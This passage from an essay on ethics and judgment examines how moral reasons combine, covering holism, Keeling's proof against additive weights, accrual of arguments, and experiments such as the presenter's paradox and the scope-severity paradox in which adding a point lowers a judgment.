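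We might define a reason against an act as a feature that would make the act wrong if nothing else mattered, but holists cannot accept this definition. It ignores the rest of the setting, so if lying is a reason against a remark in one setting, it is a reason against a remark in every setting.

We might instead define a reason for an act as a feature whose removal would make the act less right. A test of monotonicity relies on something like this when it treats a change in the verdict as a sign of which way a feature counts. But holists expect the removal of one feature to change what the others contribute. In Dancy's example, friendship is a reason to do something for a friend, yet doing the same thing for someone who was not a friend might be even better. Many would dispute that description, as Berker notes, but a holist has to allow for such cases.

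The remaining option is that a reason contributes to an act's being right, or simply counts in its favour. This again raises Berker's question of how particularists, without a formula, could know that reasons for an act always contribute in its favour and reasons against it always contribute against it. Berker suggests that they might do better to give up individual reasons and hold that only the whole situation determines the verdict. But they would then also lose their main argument for particularism, which begins with how individual reasons behave.

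Lechler replies that particularists need not know how reasons combine in every possible case. Their view does not imply that a contribution in favor of an act ever becomes a contribution against it, or the reverse, when reasons are combined. They can also say that reasons have combined in an orderly way in every case they have considered, and they can judge what a reason contributes to one case without a formula for all the others. Lechler adds that, in Dancy's picture of reasoning, we take in one fact at a time, and each may lead us to revise the weight we gave to earlier ones, so we are not waiting for all the weights and then adding them up.

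Lechler's reply makes it reasonable for particularists to keep talking about reasons, but it gives a tester only limited help. That reasons have combined as expected so far is some evidence about how they will combine in the next case, but it does not show which way a feature counts to begin with. Lechler's treatment of a joke that Dancy borrows shows how easily people confuse the two questions. A diner complains that the food in a restaurant is terrible and the portions are too small. Dancy treats this as a case where a second reason against going makes the restaurant more attractive. Lechler answers that if you have to eat terrible food, small portions are not a reason against going at all. The size of the portions has changed its valence, so the restaurant should become more attractive, as it does.

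### Features that may keep their direction

McNaughton and Rawling accept holism for most features, but they think some reasons are universal, meaning that they count in the same direction in every setting. On their view, it always counts against an act that it would cause someone else undeserved harm or breach someone's trust. They don't include lying, because in some games it doesn't count against an act. But they think that whenever there is a moral reason not to lie, some universal reason is also present, such as harm to an innocent person.

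Dancy asks why variable reasons should need invariable ones behind them. McNaughton and Rawling concede that they have no argument that universal reasons are necessary and say only that they find them in morality as it is. They also admit that the example of trust may be uninteresting, since the idea of fidelity already includes having a reason not to breach it. Still, the disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Dancy has conceded, as Berker notes, that a few reasons may always count the same way, probably including the intentional infliction of undeserved pain.

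Universal reasons are usually described with moral words such as "undeserved", so anyone who uses these reasons in a test still has to decide who deserves what. Cullity thinks that some can be described without moral words. He argues that inflicting suffering on others for your own enjoyment always counts against an act, and is in fact always wrong. Even if you had to hurt an evil megalomaniac to save the world, it would be wrong to do it for fun. Adding the motive to the description produces further examples, such as stealing for enjoyment.

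A feature that always counts against an act may, in some settings, also count for it. Suppose someone threatens to inflict an undeserved injury on five people unless you inflict the same injury on one. The injury is still a reason against giving in, but inflicting it would also prevent the other five. If each unit of severity counts 1 for each person, an injury of severity 10 gives 50 − 10 = 40 in favour of giving in, and an injury of severity 20 gives 100 − 20 = 80, so making the injury worse strengthens the case for inflicting it. To avoid this, a tester would have to make the one person's injury worse without changing the threatened injuries.

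Dancy prefers what he calls default reasons, which are considerations that are reasons unless something prevents it. They "arrive switched on", in his phrase, though circumstances may switch them off. Other considerations arrive switched off and need a suitable setting to become reasons. That an act would be just is a default reason to do it, so we need an explanation only when its justice doesn't count in its favour.

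Ross had said something similar about pleasure, which he thought good unless it is undeserved or expresses a bad disposition. A tester could check a story for both exceptions. Dancy, as McNaughton and Rawling read him, would not accept a list of exceptions drawn up in advance.

They also doubt that the idea of "nothing to explain" is clear. Someone who wrongly believes that a disabler is present does need an explanation of why justice counts as usual. And if a default reason needs no explanation because it needs no enabler, this conflicts with Dancy's view that every reason for an act needs at least one enabler, the person's ability to do it. Dancy could answer that ability does not help to explain *why* justice counts in favour, but he would then have to say which enablers do. A tester need not settle this, because it is usually clear enough which direction needs explaining; people don't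 ask, for example, why a worse injury is a stronger reason to help.

Under atomism, or where reasons are universal, a tester can count a reversal as an error, provided that the change to the story strengthens only the intended reason. People who disagree about whether a pleasure is innocent or a harm undeserved will still disagree about the result. With default reasons, the check is more modest, and a judge whose verdict reverses must explain what is unusual about the case. The tester can then try that explanation on other cases, as with a claim about a disabler.

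A particularist who accepts no defaults can still ask a judge whether a feature counts for or against the act in the case at hand. Suppose Helen says that her friend's enjoyment counts against what he is doing to the waiter, and then becomes more approving when she learns that he enjoyed it more than she had thought. She has to withdraw what she said or name another reason whose weight has changed. If particularists follow Berker's suggestion and give up individual reasons, the question of which way his enjoyment counts has no answer. The tester could then ask only that Helen give the same verdict on two cases alike in every respect that could matter, such as the same scene with a different name for the waiter.

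## Reasons that support less together than apart

A reason's contribution can change when there is another reason on the same side. Nair's *“Adding Up” Reasons* begins with a case where two reasons combine as we would expect. The only way across town is a bridge with a $25 toll, and you would like to see a film and try a restaurant on the other side. Neither alone is worth the toll, but the two together are. If the toll counts 25 against crossing and each attraction counts 20 in favour, one attraction gives 20 − 25 = −5 and both give 40 − 25 = 15. Philosophers call this joint support the accrual of the reasons.

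Now suppose that the film has only one showing and the restaurant only one sitting, both at the same hour. Each is still a reason to cross, but you can enjoy only one of them, so the total stays at −5. (If the film might be sold out, the restaurant would be worth something as a backup.)

Reasons can also fail to add up because they overlap. In an example Nair takes from Itai Sher, the fact that a treatment would prolong your life by at least one year is a reason to have it, and so is the fact that it would prolong your life by at least two years. If each year counts for 10, adding the two reasons gives 10 + 20 = 30. But two years count for only 20, and the sum is too high because the second fact already includes the first.

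In both cases the extra reason does not change the verdict, which the weak form of monotonicity allows. Other pairs of reasons are harder to reconcile with this form.

### Heat, rain and a party

Heat and rain were a problem for the result model of precedent because each alone is a reason to stay at home, but together they can be a reason to go running. For another runner, rain only makes the heat more bearable, so the two together are still a reason to stay at home, but a weaker one than either alone. Nair also quotes a medical example from Horty, in which two symptoms each suggest a different disease, and the same drug treats both diseases. Together, the symptoms suggest a third disease, for which the drug is wrong. A doctor who would prescribe the drug for either symptom alone, but not for both together, is reasoning well.

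Nair's clearest example concerns the belief that exactly one of two men, John and Bill, will come to a party. Suppose the chances are 0.5 that neither comes, 0.2 that only John does, 0.2 that only Bill does, and 0.1 that both do. The chance that exactly one comes is then 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. If you learn that John is coming, the remaining possibilities are "only John" and "both", and the chance rises to 0.2/0.3, or about 0.67. Learning instead that Bill is coming also raises it to about 0.67. But if you learn that both are coming, it falls to 0.

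Nair uses a measure of evidence that shows when this cannot happen. The strength with which evidence E supports a hypothesis H is

log [P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)],

which is positive when E is more likely if H is true than if it is false. The strengths of two pieces of evidence add up if the two are independent given H and also independent given not-H. In other words, once you know whether H is true, learning one piece of evidence does not change the probability of the other. Two positive strengths then have a positive sum, so two pieces of evidence that each support H cannot count against it together.

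The party fails both parts of the condition. If exactly one man comes, Bill's chance of coming is 0.5, but it drops to 0 if John comes. If both or neither come, Bill's chance is 0.1/0.6, or about 0.17, and it rises to 1 if John comes.

In a contrasting example, two strangers separately tell Helen that the cyclist is badly hurt. She starts with a probability of 0.4, and each stranger is three times as likely to say this if it is true as if it is false. Each report therefore triples the odds, from 2:3 to 2:1 and then to 6:1, so the probability rises from 0.4 to 0.67 and then to 0.86. The first step is the same in both examples, because John is also three times as likely to come if exactly one man comes as if not.

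Two facts can support less together than apart even if they are almost unrelated in general. John and Bill each have a 0.3 chance of coming. The chance that both come is 0.1, close to the 0.09 it would be if they decided independently. In Nair's version the men dislike each other and avoid meeting, but the reversal does not depend on that.

One way to extend the condition to action is to adopt Stephen Kearns and Daniel Star's theory that a reason for an act is evidence that you ought to do it. The film and the restaurant then add up as reasons to cross the bridge if they are independent given that you ought to cross, and also given that you ought not. Estimating the probabilities that determine independence requires knowing which facts tend to accompany acts that people ought to do, so someone who is unsure which acts those are will be unsure about the probabilities too.

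### What additive weights cannot represent

The party example has an "exactly one" pattern. In *A dilemma for reasons additivity*, Geoff Keeling (2021) proves that additive weights cannot produce this pattern. In his example, a bomb that would destroy all life has one switch in London and one in Chicago. Both are up, and the bomb explodes only if the switches are in opposite positions. Two villains, unaware of each other, each plan to flip one switch at midnight. We ought to panic if exactly one of them gets past the guards.

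Let x₁ be 1 if the London villain gets through and −1 if not, and let x₂ do the same for Chicago. On the additive model, there are weights w₁ and w₂ such that we ought to panic exactly when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ ≥ 0. We ought not to panic if both villains get through, so

w₁ + w₂ < 0.

We ought not to panic if neither does, so

−w₁ − w₂ < 0.

Adding the two lines gives 0 < 0, which is impossible.

Scoring an absent factor as 0 and adding a constant b to the total does not help either. The pattern would then require w₁ + b ≥ 0 and w₂ + b ≥ 0 for one villain, b < 0 for none, and w₁ + w₂ + b < 0 for both. Adding the first two conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≥ 0, which contradicts the sum of the last two, w₁ + w₂ + 2b < 0.

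Keeling thinks the additive model can survive this example, because its defenders can say that the real reason to panic is that the bomb will explode. His objection instead concerns two more ordinary patterns. In the first, you should act only if both factors are present. If you are meeting a secret agent in a pub and know that she will be wearing a grey trenchcoat and a Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament badge, you should believe that a woman is the agent only if she is wearing both. In the second, either factor is enough. If you still need baked beans and a purple scarf, you should go into a shop that sells either.

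| Factors present | Both needed | Either suffices | Exactly one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | No | No | No |
| Only the first | No | Yes | Yes |
| Only the second | No | Yes | Yes |
| Both | Yes | Yes | No |

When an absent factor counts −1 and both weights are equal, one factor without the other gives a total of 0. Either factor therefore suffices if the act requires a total of at least 0, but both are needed if it requires a total above 0. Unequal weights don't change this. For both factors to be needed when the threshold is at least 0, we would need w₁ − w₂ < 0 and w₂ − w₁ < 0, which add up to the contradiction 0 < 0. The proof that either factor can't suffice under the other threshold is the same with the signs reversed. Keeling concludes that the model can fit one pattern or the other but not both.

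The toll bridge suggests a solution. If absent attractions count 0 and the toll counts 25 against crossing, it takes two attractions worth 20 each to justify crossing. If the toll drops to $15 and counts 15, either attraction is enough. Keeling considers adding a constant of this kind but objects that the background reasons in his cases are balanced, so the constant is "one reason too many". The constant would also have to differ between the two patterns, and choosing it by looking at which pattern the verdicts follow would be circular. The circularity objection has less force when we can identify the constant beforehand, as with a toll or the harm of approaching the wrong woman about a secret.

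Even if Keeling's dilemma succeeds, it doesn't affect monotonicity. In the columns for "both needed" and "either suffices", adding a factor never changes a yes to a no. In the "exactly one" column it does, and relabelling the factors can't remove the violation. If we say that the first factor counts for the act, adding it to the second changes a yes to a no, and if we say that it counts against the act, adding it when the second is absent changes a no to a yes.

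Some patterns satisfy monotonicity but fit no additive weights, whatever the constant. Suppose a hospital honours a refusal of treatment if the patient signed it and a doctor witnessed it, or if the patient wrote it by hand and dated it, but no other pair of these features is enough. This rule satisfies monotonicity because adding a feature never makes a valid refusal invalid. Let s, w, h and d be the weights of the signature, witness, handwriting and date, and let t be the total needed. The two accepted pairs require s + w ≥ t and h + d ≥ t, so the four weights must add up to at least 2t. But a signature and handwriting alone are not enough, and neither are a witness and a date, so s + h < t and w + d < t. This would make the same four weights add up to less than 2t, so no additive weights fit the rule.

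### The additive fallacy and organic unities

Philosophers often test whether a factor matters by comparing two cases that differ only in that factor. In 1975, James Rachels described two men who each stand to inherit money if a young cousin dies. Smith drowns his cousin in the bath. Jones enters the bathroom intending to do the same, but his cousin slips, hits his head and drowns while Jones watches. The two men seem equally bad, and Rachels concluded that killing is not in itself worse than letting die.

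Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, objected that such arguments assume each factor makes a separate contribution to a sum. Without that assumption, a factor could make a difference in many cases but not in others. Suppose we rate wrongness from 0 to 100, and letting a child die for money already scores 100. Killing the child for money could not score higher, even though killing might add 20 to the wrongness of other acts.

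A test of weak monotonicity assumes less than Rachels's argument, because it allows a factor to make no difference. But a tester who finds that a factor counts against an act in one pair of cases, and expects the same in another, also assumes that the factor works the same way in both.

G. E. Moore questioned additivity about value in *Principia Ethica* (1903). He held that the value of a whole may differ from the sum of the values of its parts, and he called such wholes organic unities. Punishment is one of his examples. Wickedness and pain are both bad, but Moore thought that wickedness punished with pain might be better on the whole than the same wickedness unpunished. If the wickedness is worth −10 and the pain −5, their sum is −15, but on Moore's view the whole might be worth −8, which is better than the wickedness alone.

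The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz is not convinced by apparent counterexamples of this kind. Happiness seems to make things better when the happy person is virtuous and worse when the person is vicious, but Schwarz replies that only the virtuous person has what she deserves. The same reply fits Moore's example if getting what one deserves is a separate good worth 7. The total is then −10 − 5 + 7 = −8, which is the sum of the separate values.

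Schwarz treats additivity as a constraint on how we should identify ultimate values, not as a discovery about value. In his view, if people think that all they ultimately want is to be rich and famous, and then notice that these two values don't add up, they should revise their list of ultimate values. As with dominance, no example can refute additivity if we may always revise the list. For the same reason, a tester can't assume that a judge has made a mistake when values don't add up, because the mistake might be in the list.

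### Principles for combining arguments

Researchers who model legal argument on computers must decide how a program should treat several arguments for one conclusion. Pollock denied that such arguments accrue, although he found the idea natural. Verheij replied that they do, since arguments that would each be defeated alone may survive together, as the film and the restaurant together outweigh the toll.

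Prakken's *A Study of Accrual of Arguments, with Applications to Evidential Reasoning* proposes three principles that any treatment of accrual should satisfy. One is that an accrual is sometimes weaker than its elements. Besides heat and rain, Prakken mentions two witnesses from a group whose members are more likely to confirm one another's statements when those statements are false. Suppose a claim has a 50% chance of being true. If it is true, each witness has an independent 60% chance of supporting it. If it is false, there is a 30% chance that they have agreed to support it, and otherwise neither does. Hearing one witness raises the probability to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.3), or 67%. Hearing both raises it only to 0.36/(0.36 + 0.3), or 55%.

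Another principle is that an accrual makes its elements inapplicable, so reasons that have been combined no longer apply individually. Suppose heat and rain each count 8 against running when alone but only 3 together, and not having run for two days counts 5 in favour. On a hot, rainy day the runner should go, because 5 is more than 3. The weight of 8 for rain alone does not apply, because it is also hot.

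Prakken's remaining principle is that flawed arguments must not accrue. If a witness was hallucinating, a court should drop that testimony before combining the rest. Under this principle, people first examine each reason separately and then weigh the ones that pass.

Because reasons can interact, Prakken concludes that we can't in general calculate the strength of a combination of reasons from their individual strengths. Somebody has to judge each combination, and five reasons have 31 combinations, including each reason alone. In a later paper, *Modelling Accrual of Arguments in ASPIC+* (2019), Prakken criticises the earlier model because the number of arguments to consider grows exponentially.

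Brown (2014), in *The composition of reasons*, offers a philosophical account that fits this conclusion. Several reasons combine by forming a larger reason that contains them, and their combined weight is the weight of that larger reason. Brown argues that the whole reasons are fundamental, not their smallest parts. If so, adding rain to heat replaces one whole reason with another, and the weight of rain alone does not determine whether the new reason is heavier than the old one.

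Gradual argumentation studies networks in which arguments have numerical strengths. Its axioms seem to conflict with Prakken's claim that accruals can be weaker than their elements. Under Mossakowski and Neuhaus's Parent Monotony, a new supporter can't by itself make an argument less acceptable. So a modeller can't treat heat and rain as two independent supporters of staying at home and still show that they support it less together. The modeller has to add that rain attacks the argument from heat and that heat attacks the argument from rain. If this reduces each argument's support from 8 to 1.5, their total support is 3. Parent Monotony allows support to fall from 8 with heat alone to 3 with both, because rain has weakened the argument from heat.

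The axiom of Impact causes a different problem when reasons overlap. It requires every credible supporter to raise the conclusion's degree if that degree has room to rise. If a network already contains "the treatment gives at least two more years", adding "it gives at least one more year" would have to strengthen the case for treatment, which is wrong. The axiom does not account for overlap, so the modeller has to remove it before drawing the network.

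### Restricting the requirement to fundamental reasons

Most defenders of addition respond to these cases by limiting which reasons it applies to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on weighing reasons gives a version that Tucker calls Restricted Addition. On this version, non-overlapping fundamental reasons for maximal options always combine by addition if we hold fixed everything that enables, disables or modifies reasons.

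A fundamental reason is one that does not get its force from any other reason. Heat and rain count against running only because they make it unpleasant, so the fundamental reason is how unpleasant the run would be. Wedgwood similarly distinguishes values from the facts people cite as reasons.

Fundamental reasons can still overlap. The fact that shooting Vic would cause him pain is a reason not to shoot him, and so is the fact that it would cause him severe pain, but we can't simply add their weights. In *A Holist Balance Scale*, Tucker (2022) compares this with weighing a phone. The top 60% and the bottom 60% of its weight add up to 120%, so we have to subtract the middle 20% that we counted twice.

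A maximal option is, roughly, one that includes everything else you would do along with it. "Cross the bridge" is not maximal, because it leaves open what you do afterwards. "Cross and see the film" comes closer. When the film and the meal are at the same hour, no maximal option includes both, so none has both reasons in its favour. Tucker's own reply is that the two reasons to cross come from incompatible ends, and adding them would be like adding a reason for the meal to a reason against it.

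We can restrict monotonicity in the same way, so that it applies only when the added reason is fundamental, overlaps with no other reason, and leaves all conditions and modifiers unchanged. In those cases, the added reason must not count against its own side. The restricted principle is useful as a test only if we can tell whether a case meets these conditions without first deciding what the verdict should be, and in many cases we can.

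| Case | Why the support doesn't add up | What settles this without a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Film and restaurant at the same hour | You can enjoy only one | The timetable |
| One more year and two more years | The reasons overlap | Logic, since two years include one |
| Heat and rain | Both matter through discomfort | The runner's rating of the discomfort |
| Two symptoms | Both matter through the disease | Medical evidence |
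| Two switches | Both matter through the explosion | The wiring of the bomb |
| Moore's punishment | Desert may be a further value | Nothing: it takes a moral judgment |

The heat and rain row also depends on the assumption that discomfort is the fundamental reason, which is itself a moral or practical judgment. But a tester can make that judgment before asking whether the runner should go, and few people will dispute it.

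Tucker discusses a harder case, in which benefiting Bert counts 10, benefiting Ernie counts 10, and benefiting both counts only 18. The benefits seem fundamental, and they don't overlap. Tucker says that each attenuates the other from 10 to 9, which gives 18. This is not a reversal, since benefiting both still counts more than benefiting one. But the same method would work if benefiting both counted only 8, since each benefit could attenuate the other to 4. Adding Ernie's benefit would then change a modifier, so the restricted requirement would not apply, and a judge could prefer helping Bert alone without violating it.

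Dalia Drai objects that this makes addition trivially easy to defend, because someone can always choose weights and modifiers that fit the verdict. Tucker does infer weights from verdicts. For example, if you must save five lives instead of eating a cookie, he infers that the lives weigh more. He compares this with how physicists infer the behavior of electrons from what they can observe. He replies that these inferences must hold across many cases, so if Bert's and Ernie's benefits attenuate each other, the benefits to any other two people should normally do so too.

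A tester can therefore test the claim against other cases, as with a claim about a disabler. Most people who said that benefiting both men counts for less than benefiting one would abandon the claim once they saw it implied that rescuing two strangers is less worthwhile than rescuing one. However, this test relies on verdicts about the other cases. If those verdicts all come from the judge being tested, a judge who always thought it worse to help two people than one would pass.

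## Why people lower a judgment when a supporting point is added

People sometimes judge two bad things together to be less bad than one of them alone. In one experiment, students thought a fine with community service was less severe than the same fine alone. In another, people judged a fraud with thirty victims to be less serious than a fraud with three. Some reversals look like mistakes in combining reasons, but others may come from sensible inferences about why somebody mentioned the added point.

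### Averaging instead of adding

In *Morality Judgments*, Birnbaum (1972) tested the psychologist Norman Anderson's theory that people judge each deed separately and then average the results. He asked students in Los Angeles questions such as how wrong it is to both pocket a tip left for the waitress and poison a neighbour's dog.

First, 81 students rated single deeds for wrongness on a scale from 1 to 9. Poisoning the dog averaged 8.05, pocketing the tip 5.15, and keeping a dime found in a telephone booth 1.21. Someone who adds the ratings would give poisoning the dog and keeping the dime a combined 9.26. Someone who averages them would give 4.63, and so would judge the two deeds together much less wrong than poisoning the dog alone.

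The full averaging model gives each deed a weight and includes an initial impression, which is the judgment people start from before they hear about any deed:

J = (w₀s₀ + w₁s₁ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₀ + w₁ + … + wₙ).

Here J is the overall judgment, s₀ is the initial impression, s₁ to sₙ are the badness of the deeds, and each w is a weight. Suppose the initial impression is 0 and every weight is 1. One deed of badness 8 gives a judgment of 8/2 = 4. Adding a second deed of badness 8 raises the judgment to 16/3, or about 5.3, but adding one of badness 2 instead lowers it to 10/3, or about 3.3. The second deed lowers the judgment whenever its badness is below 4, the current judgment, and raises it whenever its badness is above 4.

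With fixed weights, averaging gives the wrong result only when a deed is added. If an existing deed gets worse, as when the second goes from 2 to 5, the judgment rises from 3.3 to 4.3, as monotonicity requires. A judge who averages can therefore pass every test that strengthens an existing reason and still fail a test that adds a new one.

Birnbaum then had 100 students rate 25 pairs of deeds, and 38 others rate 64 pairs. The averaging model predicted the ratings well, with correlations of 0.94 and 0.95. But when one deed was much worse than the other, the pair's rating was closer to that of the worse deed than a plain average would be. Birnbaum suggested that serious wrongs may carry more weight, perhaps because they call for punishment. If we ignore the initial impression and give the dog three times the weight of the dime, the pair scores (3 × 8.05 + 1.21)/4 = 6.34. This is still less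 than the dog's score alone, 8.05, as it would be for any positive weight on the dime.

A judge whose weights grow with badness can even give a lower score when an existing deed gets worse. Suppose deeds of badness 9, 4 and 1 have weights of 3, 1 and 0.1. The deeds of badness 9 and 1 together score (27 + 0.1)/3.1, or about 8.7. If the milder deed worsens from 1 to 4, the score drops to (27 + 4)/4 = 7.75, because the judge had almost ignored that deed and now gives it enough weight to pull down the average.

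Some evidence suggests that people use unequal weights. Forsyth (1985), in *Individual Differences in Information Integration During Moral Judgment*, found that a model with unequal weights fitted the judgments of people with strong moral ideals. They gave less weight to whether someone had followed a moral norm when the consequences were extremely bad. Riskey and Birnbaum (1974), in a paper subtitled "Two rights don't make up for a wrong", reached a related conclusion about mixtures of good and bad deeds.

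Birnbaum's 1972 experiments don't show directly that adding a mild deed lowers a judgment. Different students rated the single deeds, and every later question was about two deeds. When the number of deeds is always two, the average is always half the sum, so judgments of pairs alone can't show whether people average or add. A direct test has to use the same question for one item alone and for that item with another added.

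### A small penalty on top of a large one

In *The Presenter's Paradox*, Weaver, Garcia and Schwarz (2011) asked 112 students to imagine a road sign that gave the penalty for littering. For some students the penalty was a $750 fine, and for others it was the same fine plus 2 hours of community service. On a severity scale from 1 to 7, the fine alone averaged 5.83 and the combined penalty 5.22. Adding community service to the fine makes nobody better off, so the students violated dominance as a group, although no student saw both signs.

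The researchers also asked 29 government employees which penalty they would recommend to a governor who wanted to reduce littering, and 25 chose the combined one. The paradox in the paper's title is that people who design an offer or a threat include every point in its favour, while the people who receive it seem to average the points. Students likewise rated a scholarship of $1,750 as more generous (4.29 out of 7) than one of $1,750 plus $15 for textbooks (3.34).

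When Weaver and colleagues told participants to memorise the parts of the scholarship instead of forming a general impression, the participants' judgments came closer to the sum of the parts' values. This suggests that people can add these values but tend not to when they want an overall impression.

An added point may lower a judgment even if it is irrelevant. In 1981, Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley gave the name "dilution effect" to people's tendency to make less extreme predictions from a telling fact when irrelevant facts accompany it. Averaging can explain this if people count an irrelevant fact as neutral and include it in the average. In a moral test, mentioning the colour of the cyclist's jacket could then make the case for stopping seem weaker.

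### More victims, milder judgments

In 2010, Loran Nordgren and Mary-Hunter Morris McDonnell reported that more victims can lead to a milder judgment, which they called the scope-severity paradox. Averaging explains this effect less well, because the average harm is the same if thirty people each suffer as much as three did.

Cognition and Culture's *The scope-severity paradox* describes a study in which sixty people read about a financial adviser who had defrauded his clients. Those who read that he had 30 victims judged the crime less serious than those who read that he had 3. They also recommended a shorter prison sentence, according to Kellogg School of Management's *The 'scope-severity paradox'* (2010). When asked to describe a victim, people who had read about 3 listed three more traits on average than people who had read about 30. Nordgren and McDonnell concluded that people respond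 to how vividly they can picture a victim, and that a victim in a large group is harder to picture.

A further experiment supported this. Readers of a story about a company that sold tainted food punished the company less when it had harmed more people, but readers who also saw one victim's photograph, name and occupation punished it neither less nor more. Their judgments satisfied weak monotonicity but violated strict monotonicity, even though the scale left plenty of room to distinguish the two crimes.

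Nordgren and McDonnell also examined 133 US court cases from 2000 to 2009 in which companies or others had negligently exposed people to asbestos, lead paint or toxic mould. ABA Journal's *Study Shows Why Caylee Anthony Gets More Press Than Mass Genocide* reports that punitive damages fell as the number of victims rose. This is weaker evidence than the experiments because the cases differed in many other ways. The Trades Union Congress's *Multiple killers face lower penalties* quotes an objection from *The Guardian* that companies that harm many people are probably larger, with better lawyers and responsibility that is harder to trace.

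Konis, Haran and colleagues (2016), in *A Sorrow Shared Is a Sorrow Halved*, tested the same idea with new stories. In one, a dentist postpones the appointments of patients in pain so he can go fishing. The researchers told 127 people that this affected 1, 3 or 10 patients, then asked them what the smallest fair compensation for each patient would be and how much they supported suspending the dentist's licence and suing him. The third column shows the compensation per patient multiplied by the number of patients.

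| Patients | Compensation for each ($) | Total compensation ($) | Support for sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,562 | 2,562 | 5.72 |
| 3 | 981 | 2,943 | 3.23 |
| 10 | 1,444 | 14,444 | 4.15 |

The reversal is in the sanctions, where people were harshest on the dentist who had harmed only one patient. Total compensation shows no reversal, since the dentist would pay more for harming more people. Konis and colleagues noticed a possible justification for the harsher sanctions. A dentist with one patient waiting could easily have treated that patient before leaving, so the harm was perhaps less excusable.

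Their next story removed this difference. A financial adviser leaves work early without acting on a warning, and every client with the affected shares loses $2,500. The 91 readers rated harm, breach of trust and guilt at an average of 6.34 out of 10 when there was one client, 5.55 when there were five unconnected clients, and 5.91 when five clients shared a plan. But these questions were mostly about what each client suffered, and five people who each suffer slightly less can still suffer more in total. The adviser's guilt is closer to an overall verdict, so a lower rating for it would be a reversal. The readers did not rate sanctions, so the experiment does not show whether the dentist's case was a mistake.

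In a final experiment, 81 students received false feedback on their own performance and then learned of the deception. Those who thought they were the only ones deceived felt worse and judged the deception more immoral than those who knew others had been deceived too. Vividness can't explain this, since people can easily picture themselves. But students who thought they were alone may have suspected that the deceiver singled them out, which would give them another reason to object.

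In a comment on the Cognition and Culture article, the psychologist Brent Strickland suggested another explanation, that people represent numbers up to about three precisely and larger numbers only roughly. If so, judgments should differ between 3 and 30 victims but not between 1 and 3. But in the dentist's case, the large difference was between 1 and 3, and the difference between 3 and 10 could easily have been chance.

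In *Is a 'Bad Individual' more Condemnable than Several 'Bad Individuals'?*, Grolleau, Ibanez and Mzoughi (2020) varied the number of offenders instead. They asked 779 people in France to judge one person's fraud when 1, 2 or 30 people had committed such frauds, and found that the number had no clear effect on the judgments. About half the participants chose the highest severity rating, which left little room for an effect to show. A milder judgment when there were more offenders would not have violated monotonicity anyway, because other people's frauds are not obviously a reason to judge this person more harshly.

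People usually take the amount of harm into account. Rottman and Young (2019) found that judgments of harmful acts were highly sensitive to how often someone did them and how much damage they caused. Judgments of "impure" acts, such as disgusting sexual behaviour, were much less sensitive to either. The reversals therefore seem to depend on the particular story and how the question is asked.

### Judging both versions side by side

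Hsee (1998) found that people valued a set of 24 intact pieces of dinnerware more highly than a set with 31 intact pieces, including the same 24, plus a few broken ones. They also valued an overfilled cup of ice cream more highly than an underfilled cup that held more. Both effects occurred only when different people judged the two options; people who saw the options together preferred the one with more. *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (2025), a talk at the psychology conference SIPS, reports a replication of three of Hsee's studies with 403 participants. The "less is better" effect appeared in all three, with differences of 0.99, 0.32 and 0.76 standard deviations, compared with 0.70, 0.74 and 0.97 in the originals. The preference for more when people saw both options was weaker than expected.

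According to Hsee, people who see only one option judge it by whatever is easy to evaluate. Few people know whether eight ounces is a lot of ice cream, but anyone can see whether the cup is full. Similarly, broken plates are plainly bad, while the number of intact ones means little without another set for comparison. People who see both sets can easily tell that one contains everything usable in the other and more.

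The same thing happens with the two penalties for littering. When people see them side by side, there is nothing to average, because both include the $750 and the only difference is the 2 hours of service, which can only make a penalty harsher. A person who sees only one sign has to form an impression of the whole penalty, and the 2 hours of service may make it seem minor.

People who judge different versions may also use the same numbers to mean different things. Birnbaum showed this in 1999 by asking some people how large the number 9 is and others how large 221 is. On average, 9 got the higher rating, because 9 seems large among single digits and 221 seems small among three-digit numbers. A reader who rates a fraud against 30 people as "6 out of 10" may likewise be comparing it with other large frauds. This explains the lower severity ratings better than the shorter prison sentences, because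 a year in prison has a fixed meaning.

In *The Presenter's Paradox Revisited*, Krüger, Mata and Ihmels (2014) argue that much of the difference between designers and recipients arose because the designers in the original experiments saw both versions, while the recipients saw only one. In three experiments, they varied people's role independently of whether they saw one version or both. Whatever their role, people preferred the larger bundle when they saw both versions and were largely indifferent when they saw only one. This only partly replicates the original result, because indifference satisfies the weak form of monotonicity.

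Even when people compare both versions, the order in which they judge them can affect their judgments. *Reluctance to Downplay Harm* (2022), which reports four experiments with 2,931 participants, found that people who had first condemned the lesser of two wrongs were willing to condemn the greater one more harshly. But people who had started with the greater wrong were reluctant to condemn the lesser one much less harshly, perhaps because that would seem to excuse it.

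Comparing cases can also change what people believe about a moral question. In *If You're Going to Do Wrong, at Least Do It Right*, Barak-Corren, Tsay and colleagues had people consider together two dilemmas that are usually judged separately. People then stopped distinguishing between intended and unintended harm, and either favoured acting in both cases, to save more lives, or rejected acting in both. Someone who thinks that intentions matter will not accept that these joint verdicts are better. The littering penalties avoid this problem because extra work makes a penalty harsher under every theory.

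### Weak arguments as bad news

Some judgments should fall when a favourable point is added, because the choice of point is evidence too. Suppose a referee writes that a candidate called James is polite and punctual. Both are good qualities, but a reader will wonder why the referee did not mention anything better. *James Is Polite and Punctual (and Useless)* (Harris, Corner and Hahn, 2013) analyses this case as an inference that follows the rules of probability.

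In an invented example, half of all candidates are good at the job. Of the good ones, 80% have done some excellent work and 90% are punctual. Of the poor ones, 20% have done some excellent work and 60% are punctual. Among candidates of the same quality, the two facts are independent.

If you learn from an attendance record that James is punctual, the chance that he is good rises from 50% to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6) = 60%. Now suppose you learn it from a referee who knows James well and always mentions excellent work if there is any, and mentions punctuality only if there is not. The chance that a good candidate gets this letter is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. For a poor candidate it is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. The chance that James is good is therefore

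0.18/(0.18 + 0.48) = 27%.

James's punctuality raises your confidence in him when you learn of it from his record and lowers it when you learn of it from his referee. Punctuality still counts in his favour, but you have inferred from the letter that his work is not excellent, and that counts against him.

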